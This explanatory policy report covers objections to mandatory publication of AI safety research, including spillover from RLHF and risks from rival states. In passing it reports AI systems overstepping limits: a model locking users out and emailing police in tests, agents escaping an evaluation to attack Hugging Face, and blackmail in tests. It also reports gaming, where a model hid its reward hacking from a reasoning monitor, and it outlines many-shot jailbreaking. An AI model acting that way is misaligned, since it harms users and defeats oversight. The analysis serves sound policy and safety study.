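# National security and capability-spillover objections to mandatory publication of AI safety research

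## What would be published, and what are the objections?

A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known Western ones, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Frontier developers also do much of the safety research on these models, which is work meant to find, measure or reduce the harm an AI system could do. Safety research includes alignment research, which looks for ways to make a model pursue the goals and follow the rules its developer intends.

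AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much of their safety research to publish. Some lawmakers, researchers and advocacy groups want to replace that discretion with a publication mandate, a legal duty to make specified safety findings public. (A duty to report findings to a government is different because the government can keep them confidential.) Opponents object that publication would help rival states, especially China, and that much safety research also shows how to build more capable systems. The strength of both objections depends on what a mandate would cover, because "safety research" includes several kinds of documents that contain very different information.

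### Four kinds of safety output

The most familiar kind of publication is the test result or risk report. Developers usually release a new model with a "system card", which describes how they tested it and what they found. For Anthropic's May 2025 card on its Claude 4 models, testers put a model in scenarios where its users were committing serious wrongdoing, gave it access to a command line and told it to take initiative. The model frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and police. A reader learns how the model behaves but very little about how to build one.

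A safety method is closer to a recipe. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers against a written list of principles, and the developer trains it on the rewritten answers. A second round of training uses an AI system's judgements about which of two answers better fits the principles. Another laboratory with enough computing power can follow the same steps.

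Incident reports describe failures that happen outside the test plan. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

The last kind consists of attack techniques and safeguard weaknesses. In 2024 Anthropic described "many-shot jailbreaking", in which an attacker fills a long prompt with invented conversations where an assistant answers harmful questions, then ends with a real one. With enough of these conversations, the model tends to answer. Anthropic told competing developers about the weakness before publishing because attackers could use the description to carry out the attack.

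A mandate can be limited to one of these kinds, but the kinds overlap. An honest test report has to include some information about how the testers got past the safeguards, and a risk report that explains why a danger is under control has to include some information about the method that controls it.

### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic describes it as the first US safety and transparency requirements for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law exempts those reports from public-records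 requests.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice from July 2025. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a full report on each model, but they publish only summaries, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

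These regimes closely resemble each other. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the same few measures recur in American and international legislation, including a safety framework, public disclosure of that framework (often with redactions) and risk assessment.

The list does not include research. Suppose a developer discovered a training technique that halved the rate at which its models deceive their users. It would have to say in general terms that it takes measures against deception, and it might have to summarise the improved test scores, but these laws would not require it to publish the technique. Developers have to disclose even less about weaknesses in their safeguards, because the laws let them withhold details that would endanger security. The mandates that exist in late 2026 therefore require developers to publish frameworks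 and test summaries and to report incidents, mainly to governments, but they require almost nothing about methods. The objection that compulsory publication gives away alignment techniques applies to laws that have not yet been passed.

### Anthropic's draft bill and other proposals

The federal proposals would change this somewhat. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft puts the recommendations of Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, into legislative language (Anthropic, 2026). The framework applies to companies that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Those companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control,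 and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

They would then publish a safety framework, a system card for each materially more capable or less protected model, and a risk report at least every six months. An outsider should be able to follow most of the risk report's reasoning from public information and reach roughly the same conclusion about risk as someone with full access. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted version and publish a review, including a view on whether the redactions were appropriate. Incidents would be reported to a government agency within 15 days, and the reports would be exempt from public-records laws.

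The draft bill seems to keep the same division between what the public sees and what the government sees. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, relaying Politico's account, reports that developers would have to establish safety frameworks and publish transparency reports for new models, but would report critical incidents directly to the Commerce Department. In The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a company spokesperson described the duty more broadly, saying that developers must test their models and share the findings with the public.

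*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) identifies the laws at stake as SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. In those areas, states therefore could not require developers to publish more than federal law does unless they persuaded Congress to change it.

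Most of the criticism that followed concerned the conditions under which the government could block a dangerous model, but incident reporting also came up. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, and that the company was considering stricter rules. He also promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a hostile commentary in thezvi that quotes his statement at length, objects that the bill's damage thresholds of $1 billion or 50 deaths are far too high for an event like the Hugging Face attack.

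On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, still described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. By then the midterm elections had given Democrats majorities in both houses of the incoming Congress, and attention had moved to the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Trahan has since been reworking it. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version would make developers report more safety incidents and would impose disclosure duties and audits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors with few people involved. Her outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws survive, but she had not released the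 full text by 29 November, when Broadband Breakfast published *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Depending on its wording, the clause on recursive self-improvement could require developers to describe how they make models more capable, which is much more sensitive than a test score.

An older proposal would also extend disclosure further into research. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about an earlier California bill proposed that companies publish their safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. For a frontier model, it would explain how the model will come to pursue the intended goals and obey the intended principles, or at least why it will not cause a catastrophe.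 Companies could redact the public version, and no regulator would have to approve it. The purpose is to let outside scientists look for flaws in the argument. A convincing safety case would have to describe the training and monitoring it relies on, so publishing one would come closer to disclosing a safety method than anything SB 53 requires, and the two objections would apply more directly.

### Why anyone proposes a duty

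The same proposal supports disclosure on democratic grounds, arguing that the public cannot deliberate about a technology if even subject-matter experts do not know what the companies are building. A more practical worry is that voluntary publication may be declining.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had grown wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. In July 2025 Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that much of the company's safety work was unpublished.

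Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish research aimed at making models more capable, but does share safety research. Its researchers have said informally that they have considerable freedom to publish, except when others could misuse the work or when writing it up seemed to take more effort than it was worth. This policy depends on someone inside the company being able to tell safety research from capabilities research.

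This evidence is weaker than people in the debate sometimes assume. The reported DeepMind embargo covered generative AI papers that the company considered strategic, a category that probably contains more capability research than safety research. French-Owen was one employee writing from memory. Much safety work presumably goes unpublished for mundane reasons, such as a small result or a team that had moved on to the next model. All three companies have also voluntarily released substantial safety papers.

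Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Voluntary publication was therefore far from negligible. The companies also withhold some research, but the count cannot show what share, because nobody outside them knows how many studies they completed over the same period.

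Supporters of a mandate can instead argue from incentives. When Anthropic published tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail, it drew a lot of hostile coverage, while a company that had run similar tests and said nothing would have drawn none. In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic argued that without a legal requirement, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure. If every large developer had to publish, those that disclose such results would no longer be at a disadvantage. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its competitors do what it already does, but the argument would hold whoever made it.

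### The two objections

Both objections turn on what a reader can carry away from a published finding, and here a few terms are needed.

A trained model consists of an enormous set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. It requires many outputs, which an ordinary paying customer may be able to collect. An algorithmic insight is an idea about how to build or train a model, and it can be small enough for a person to remember and take to a new employer. None of the laws and bills above would make a developer publish its weights, and a safety paper rarely contains enough model output for distillation. The remaining risk is that publication can spread algorithmic insights. Anthropic's framework assumes that a developer can publish its assessment of the risks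 while keeping its methods secret. It requires public risk reports, but it also instructs developers to protect their weights and "algorithmic secrets" and to watch for distillation.

The national-security objection is that mandatory publication would give Chinese developers safety findings without the work of discovering them. A finding takes researchers, computing time and months of failed experiments to produce, but once it is public, a Chinese developer can learn it by reading the paper and put the resources it saved into capability. If unreliability is what keeps a government from trusting AI in its armed forces or intelligence services, a method that makes models reliable also removes that obstacle. On this view, the United States gets nothing in return unless China imposes a matching duty on its own companies. People who make this argument care about relative gains, so they may object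 to publishing a finding that helps both countries if it helps the rival more.

The capability-spillover objection applies even without a rival. Its premise is that making a model do what people intend is hard to separate from making it useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Researchers developed the technique in part as a step towards alignment. It also helped turn text predictors into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use, and the revenue paid for more capability research. If safety methods often have this effect, a publication mandate would raise capability everywhere, including among developers who would use the methods only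 to improve performance, and dangerous systems would arrive sooner.

Either the national security objection or the capability-spillover objection can be right while the other is wrong, although people often treat them as one argument. A list of prompts that defeat the safeguards on a particular American model would be useful to a hostile intelligence service, but it wouldn't make any model more capable. If every laboratory in both countries adopted the same training method within a month, their models would become more capable, but the balance between the countries would stay roughly the same.

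The two objections also fail for different reasons. The national-security objection fails if Chinese developers already have the finding, can get it some other way, cannot use it, or would use it in a way that also makes Americans safer. None of these conditions would reassure someone worried about spillover. The spillover objection fails if the research adds little to capability, or if developers would have found the same improvement anyway while trying to build a better product. Even then, a rival state might save time and money by reading the research.

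The difference also affects which remedies would work. If American developers shared their safety methods confidentially with one another and published nothing, that would partly meet the national security objection, provided the methods did not leak. It would do little about capability spillover, because those developers are best equipped to turn a safety method into a stronger model.

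## Does safety research also make AI systems more capable?

In debates about capability spillover, "capable" has two meanings. It can mean what a model can do at its best, such as proving a theorem or finding a flaw in a program, or how reliably the model does what its user wants, which largely decides whether anyone will pay for it. A safety method can make a model much more reliable while leaving its peak ability unchanged or even lowering it, which is roughly what RLHF, the most common example, did.

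### What OpenAI measured

Researchers first used RLHF in 2017, to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. They later used it to make language models write better summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages and was poor at following instructions. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments instead of the story.

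The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that a team of about 40 contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the rest. RLHF proper came next. The contractors ranked several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained another model on those rankings. That model scored GPT-3's answers to 31,000 prompts while the researchers adjusted GPT-3 to score higher.

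OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. On prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, the contractors preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training the large InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers cared about, spending more on alignment was at that point more cost-effective than training larger models. They presented this as good news for alignment, but it also illustrates the capability-spillover objection, which is that safety research can make AI systems more capable.

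The improvement was narrower than the headline result suggests. The small model presumably knew far less than the large one, but it used what it knew to answer the question. The contractors also judged answers by OpenAI's instructions, and they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. RLHF at first made the model worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss researchers call an "alignment tax". Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last stage of training recovered most of the loss. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on one test of common sense but still trailed it on two reading tests and on translation.

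The safety gains were uneven too. When a task required the model to use only the text in front of it, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt told it to be respectful, but it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic text. It was no less biased. Much of what RLHF had added was a tendency to follow instructions, so the model's safety depended on what users asked it to do.

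Safety researchers wanted a method that customers would like because developers would adopt it without being required to. Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax, because they could sell a more capable model without it. But the product improvement that makes developers likely to use an alignment method also makes the method a source of spillover.

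### Christiano's defence and the replies

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later, and Microsoft and Google were soon competing to put similar systems in their search engines. Some safety researchers concluded that RLHF had been a mistake.

Paul Christiano, who co-authored the InstructGPT paper and worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in 2023. He argued that more ambitious alignment proposals use the same ingredients as RLHF. In one, two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, whose verdict is then used to train them. He also argued that somebody had to build the simple version before anyone could find out where it fails or persuade other scientists that the failures were real.

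He thought companies could have made nearly as good a product without RLHF, by training models to imitate well-written answers, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway as it became commercially important. He expected safety research to account for only a small part of capability progress, since few people do it and they are not trying to make models more capable. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

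Christiano also argued that some of the lost time is regained later. If developers had held back RLHF, models' underlying abilities would have kept improving while the models still looked clumsy, and the eventual catch-up would have been more abrupt. Making AI look a year more advanced today might, for example, bring powerful AI forward by only six months, because chip production, investment and the training of new researchers cannot all speed up by as much. If a month of safety research is worth twice as much near the end, when there are dangerous systems to study, the six months regained then would make up for the year lost now. He still thought that by 2023 faster progress was probably harmful on balance, though less harmful than it looked.

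The most detailed reply came from a critic who estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion in extra AI investment and credited at least half of that effect to RLHF. The critic noted that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other capability-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which had hired many of the same people. This counts against the claim that somebody would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that a free chat window and a stronger underlying model explained most of ChatGPT's success. He saw only a modest difference between two earlier OpenAI models, one tuned on written examples and its successor tuned with RLHF.

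Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. The critic was counting all investment in AI in 2023, which might be $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. Both had little evidence for converting dollars into weeks, but Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought forward AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) by one to four weeks, while the critic thought eight to sixteen.

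A few weeks later, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot provided something like a natural experiment. It insulted and threatened its users, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had tuned it on example conversations without RLHF. The critic took this as evidence that imitating examples is not enough to produce a chatbot a company can sell. Others blamed poor training data, because the chatbot also repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not. The episode is weak evidence for either view because outsiders were guessing about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

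Other critics argued that a small early push has large effects later because AI progress is exponential, but exponential growth alone doesn't have this result. If capability doubles every *d* months, a discovery that multiplies it by *f* brings every later milestone forward by *d* × log₂(*f*) months. A discovery that doubles capability therefore saves one doubling time, whether it comes early or late. An early discovery has a larger effect only if its success attracts money and competitors that would otherwise have stayed away. Whether events like the launch of ChatGPT did this is an empirical question.

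All of this concerns whether OpenAI should have done the research. A publication mandate raises the narrower question of whether to publish research that would exist either way. If OpenAI had kept RLHF to itself, it could still have launched ChatGPT, but its competitors would have needed longer to catch up. The spillover from publishing was the time it saved American and Chinese competitors, which is probably a much smaller effect than that of RLHF as a whole.

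### Do safety tests measure capability?

One famous case can't show how common spillover is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined a large set of safety benchmarks, standard tests researchers use to compare models, to find out whether a high score reflects anything beyond a more capable model. If it doesn't, a developer can train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

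The researchers began with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, so it could serve as a single capability score for each model. They then ran the same models on the safety benchmarks and calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety and capability scores, which is 100% if both rank the models in the same order and −100% if the order is reversed. They treated correlations below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

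In this selection of the results, a higher score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that suit human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
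| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoid relying on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harmful, power-seeking play in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

The more capable models were better at recognising moral norms but also more inclined to flatter their users. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability while tests of behaviour do not, though they warn against relying on the distinction without measuring. The choice of formula can also matter. When they scored calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, in two common ways on the same questions, one score correlated with accuracy at 95.5% and the other at 20.1%.

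The correlation study compares different models, and the larger ones did better on many tests of both safety and capability. That means capability raises safety scores. Opponents of a mandate could cite the high correlations as evidence that safety and capability are the same thing, but the study doesn't support that. To find out whether a safety method raises capability, researchers need to train one model with and without the method and test both versions. Ouyang and colleagues did this for RLHF and found losses on several tests, although MT-Bench, which measures much the same thing that RLHF trains for, has one of the higher correlations in the correlation study's table.

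A low correlation shows only that stronger models do not automatically score better on the test, so it doesn't rule out a method's contributing to capabilities either. A reader might still learn something useful about training from a technique for reducing sycophancy. The study also covers only work that has been turned into a benchmark, and it used models available by mid-2024, many of them small.

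The results also matter for a mandate. If a law gave developers credit for publishing safety scores, they could satisfy it with scores that rise whenever they train a bigger model. The study recommends that anyone who creates a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and notes that existing benchmarks failed to separate honesty from general ability. In March 2025 the Center for AI Safety, where several of the researchers work, and Scale AI released MASK, a test that tries to separate the two. It first elicits a model's beliefs with neutral questions, then pressures the model to say something else and checks whether it contradicts itself. Larger models scored higher on knowledge but not on honesty.

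### Spillover from other kinds of safety research

Outside RLHF there is much less measurement, and the likely side effects differ a lot from one kind of work to another.

**Interpretability** is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The worry is that a tool for explaining why a model deceives its users would also help engineers learn why it is bad at algebra. The usual examples are H3 and Hyena, two language-model architectures that a Stanford group and its collaborators published in late 2022 and early 2023. Interpretability researchers had described "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The Stanford group used small tests of this copying ability to find weaknesses in alternatives to the transformer, the standard architecture, and then redesigned those alternatives. Some released models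 use Mamba, a later architecture that builds on H3. Interpretability research influenced this work by providing the basis for a diagnostic test, but the engineers designed the new architectures themselves.

In 2023, researchers who were worried about this could name only those two papers, both from the same laboratory. They had reason to expect more, because most improvements to models have come from trial and error, and as training runs become more expensive, developers may look for guidance in how models work inside. However, interpretability depends partly on software tools, which improve when thousands of people use them and report problems. One participant in the forum debate said that a world with capability six months ahead, where every engineer could inspect a model's workings, would be better than a slower world without such tools.

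**Scalable oversight** probably has the most spillover. It is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge, for instance by having a second system criticise the first. Training a model on problems beyond human experts requires a reliable signal of which answers are right, so the same methods serve safety and raw ability. The table also suggests spillover, since GPQA and QuALITY, two datasets that researchers use for oversight experiments, are both near the top. Ren and colleagues say that many oversight methods amount to repackaged ways to improve question-answering scores, and that people increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for work on improving mathematics performance. Supporters answer that this kind of supervision is indispensable if AI systems are to become more able than the people checking them, which may be true but does not reduce the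 spillover.

**AI feedback**, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, replaces some of the human judgements in RLHF with a model's. It mainly saves money and time. InstructGPT depended on contractors who had passed a screening test, whereas a model can compare millions of answers overnight. A developer with no interest in safety would also want AI feedback, because the same procedure can make a model more helpful or better at a particular task.

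**Fixes for reward hacking** also have a commercial use. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted, and customers don't want a programming assistant that rigs its tests. In March 2025 OpenAI reported on a model that had learned to cheat in this way. The researchers had another model read its written reasoning and penalised it when the reasoning showed signs of cheating. A small amount of this training made the model better behaved and better at its tasks, but with more training it learned to keep cheating while leaving its intentions out of the written reasoning. For a reader, this warning about how the method fails was more important than the gain in capability.

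Safeguards against misuse tend to have drawbacks. In early 2025, Anthropic described classifiers, separate models that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. They increased the computing needed to run the main model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A competitor who copied this system would have a safer model that was more expensive to run. According to Ren and colleagues, earlier work on robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause errors, markedly improved safety without necessarily raising general capability.

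Dangerous-capability tests ask whether a model could, for example, help somebody make a biological weapon. Publishing the score gives competitors almost nothing to build with. Publishing the questions helps them more, because a set of hard questions gives everyone a target to train towards. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was intended to enable oversight experiments, but AI companies now quote GPQA scores at product launches as proof of scientific ability. Testers also have to get the best performance out of a model, and a detailed account of how they did it would be useful to anyone who wanted a stronger one. A mandate could require publication of the results but not the questions or the detailed account.

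### How large would the side effect have to be?

Since direct measurements are scarce, Christiano proposed a rough calculation, which *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a forum post on when to withhold work, quotes and adapts. It has three quantities:

- *A* is the number of researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) as a share of all AI researchers. Christiano suggested 1% to 10%.
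- *B* is how much a safety researcher speeds up capability by accident, compared with what the same person would achieve by working on it directly. He suggested 10%.
- *C* is the harm of getting a month's capability progress early, divided by the benefit of getting a month's safety progress early. He suggested 10.

In a month, the safety researchers produce one month of safety progress and, as a by-product, advance capability by *A* × *B* months. Each month of capability progress does *C* times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, so the ratio of harm to good is *A* × *B* × *C*.

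If *A* and *B* are both 10%, the by-product is one hundredth of a month, or about seven hours. The harm outweighs the benefit only if *C* is more than 100. Christiano put *C* at 10 by asking how many other activities reduce the risk from AI about as much as safety research does, since faster capability progress leaves less time for all of them. On this reasoning, a value above 100 would require about a hundred such activities. With a value of 10, the harm is a tenth of the benefit. He thought the harm was really nearer 1% of the benefit, because research accounts for less than a third of AI progress and the rest comes from sources such as better chips and experience with products.

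The result is very sensitive to *B*, and Christiano acknowledged that many people in the field put *B* far higher than he did. Some think good alignment work adds ten times as much to capability as direct capability work does.

| *A* | *B* | *C* | Cost as a multiple of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 1 |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 1 |
| 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 10 |

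A value of 1,000% for the whole field is hard to believe. Companies pay enormous salaries to capability researchers, and would presumably have moved them to safety research if it improved capability ten times as effectively. But *B* is an average, and individual projects can differ widely from it. If 99 of 100 safety projects add nothing to capability and one adds ten times as much as an ordinary capability project, the average is 10%, which is Christiano's figure, yet withholding a single paper would remove all of the spillover. Judging by RLHF, the real distribution may be similarly lopsided. So even if the model shows that safety research is worth doing as a whole, it may be a poor guide to whether a developer should publish a particular finding.

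*C* has probably risen since 2023. Christiano expected it to grow as the wider world began to respond to AI, because faster progress would then cut short more useful preparation. Legislatures and government testing bodies are now doing some of that preparation. Even if *C* rose tenfold, the harms in his estimate would equal the benefits only with his highest value for *A*.

Some critics also deny that a month of alignment progress can be traded against a month of capability progress. They argue that alignment research is serial, with each step having to wait for the one before, while many teams can work on capability in parallel. If so, lost time would hurt alignment more than extra papers would help it. Christiano replied that they had given no real evidence for this, and the disagreement has changed little since.

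The main problem with applying the model to publication is that it weighs doing safety research against not doing it. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* adapts it to a single publication, but this changes the meaning of *A*, which now compares the readers who would use the paper for safety with those who would use it for capability. A small *A* is reassuring in Christiano's version because few people are producing spillover, but it is a bad sign in the adapted version because most of the people who learn something from the paper will use it to build stronger models. The post says that nobody can supply reliable numbers, and it advises caution when the answer depends on one of them.

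That advice leaves out how hard it is for most readers to turn a paper into a better model. It also gives little weight to how much publishing helps other safety researchers, who may be few but would otherwise have to repeat the work.

### Should alignment ideas stay private?

Some people in the forum debate go much further than case-by-case caution and hold that nearly all ideas about AI should stay among trusted alignment researchers. They argue that far more people and money go into building powerful AI than into aligning it, so anything that helps both groups mostly helps the larger one. On this view, the goal is to solve alignment before dangerous systems arrive, and very little research makes that more likely once its help to capability is counted. They also object to repeating ideas that are already public, because many developers will not have noticed them yet. They accept that secrecy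 would slow alignment research but think the alternative is worse.

Their opponents reply that few capability advances, if any, can be traced to alignment work. They also argue that the strict view is wrong about what holds developers back. Machine learning researchers have plenty of ideas, but most fail, and finding out which ones work takes experiments that use a great deal of computing time. An untested suggestion on a forum is therefore unlikely to change what a leading laboratory does.

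Another argument against secrecy rests on the relative size of the two fields. Suppose that capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and that the two groups are equally talented. If every safety researcher switched to capability work, capability progress would speed up by less than 10%, but if secrecy cut safety research by half, 50% of all safety progress would be lost. The strict side replied that RLHF did far more for products than the number of people involved would suggest. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, and whether there will be another case like it.

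Secrecy can also hold back the researchers who practise it. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* now carries a note withdrawing much of its advice, which its writer added after criticism from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. The writer had been too new to the field to judge which ideas were dangerous, and had become so anxious about helping capability even indirectly that their own progress suffered. Another commenter, who believed the alignment field had done serious harm by speeding up AI, agreed that beginners were not the problem and worried instead about people with years of experience who had made headway on the central problems.

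A middle position is more defensible than either extreme. One supporter of interpretability research proposed that a network of researchers from several organisations share results freely, on the understanding that nobody would use them to advance capability. They would publish less as the work came closer to producing real improvements in capability. He guessed that the field was not yet at that stage and that restricting publication too early would hold it back. But a frontier developer can hardly promise that its safety team's discoveries will never reach the people training its next model.

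The reply that ideas have little value until someone tests them is convincing for most forum posts, but less so for research by frontier developers, who have the computing power to test a method on a large model. When they publish, readers get both the idea and evidence that it works. A mandate that covered alignment methods would release such tested results, so the spillover objection has more force there than Christiano's averages imply. It has very little force against the risk reports and incident reports that current laws and bills mostly cover.

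## How could a published safety finding help a rival state?

Chinese developers can read an American safety paper on the day it appears. Access alone does not give China an advantage over the United States, and people who expect one propose several ways it could arise.

### Five routes to an advantage

The plainest route is that the finding improves the rival's own models, as RLHF did for the companies that copied it. Test methods can have the same effect. The prompt "think step by step", which testers use to bring out a model's best performance, raised scores on many tasks. Some reasoning models now have it in their built-in instructions, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

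A finding can also make a model reliable enough for an army or intelligence service to use, without making it more capable. Alignment methods work regardless of who chooses the model's goals. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment research, argues that these methods already serve censorship and manipulation, although it does not call for the research to stop.

Another route is that the rival saves research effort and moves it to capability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an AI race with a formula in which a country's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's:

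*U* = *m*(own) − *ψ* × *m*(rival)

Here *ψ* is a positive number that measures how intense the rivalry is. The paper uses the formula to explain why neither side slows down for safety, but it also applies to the worry about publication. A developer can use its own finding whether or not it publishes it. Publication therefore adds nothing to its country's capability except any improvements that outsiders suggest, while every researcher it lets the rival reassign raises *m*(rival).

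The same model suggests that the saving may be small. Under its assumption that alignment work slows capability growth, both countries cut that work to the lowest level they can manage, which leaves a rival little to save. If a Chinese developer put 5% of its computing into safety research and American papers made a fifth of that unnecessary, it would gain 1% of its computing for other work. The gain would be larger if a paper also helped it avoid an expensive training run that was going to fail.

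Safety reports can also reveal what the leading country's models can do. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a guide to unofficial talks between experts from different countries, notes that governments may want to keep their level of offensive AI capability secret. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list ways the United States could measure its lead over China, including spying, tracking data centres and searching public information. They warn that tests of Chinese models could mislead, because developers can make a model underperform on purpose. An American law that required candid capability reports would make it easier for China to measure the same gap. The reports would add little to what China can learn about a model on public sale, which anyone can test, but more about one that the developer still uses only internally.

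Finally, a report can expose weaknesses in deployed systems or sensitive facts that have little to do with AI. Researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage an AI system could do to it. Testing whether a model can help build a biological or nuclear weapon also draws on specialist knowledge that governments guard.

### Which kinds of research carry the most risk?

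Bucknall and colleagues group these dangers into four risks. Joint safety research could advance AI capability everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. They then rate four areas of research against each risk:

| Area | Advances capability everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
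|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

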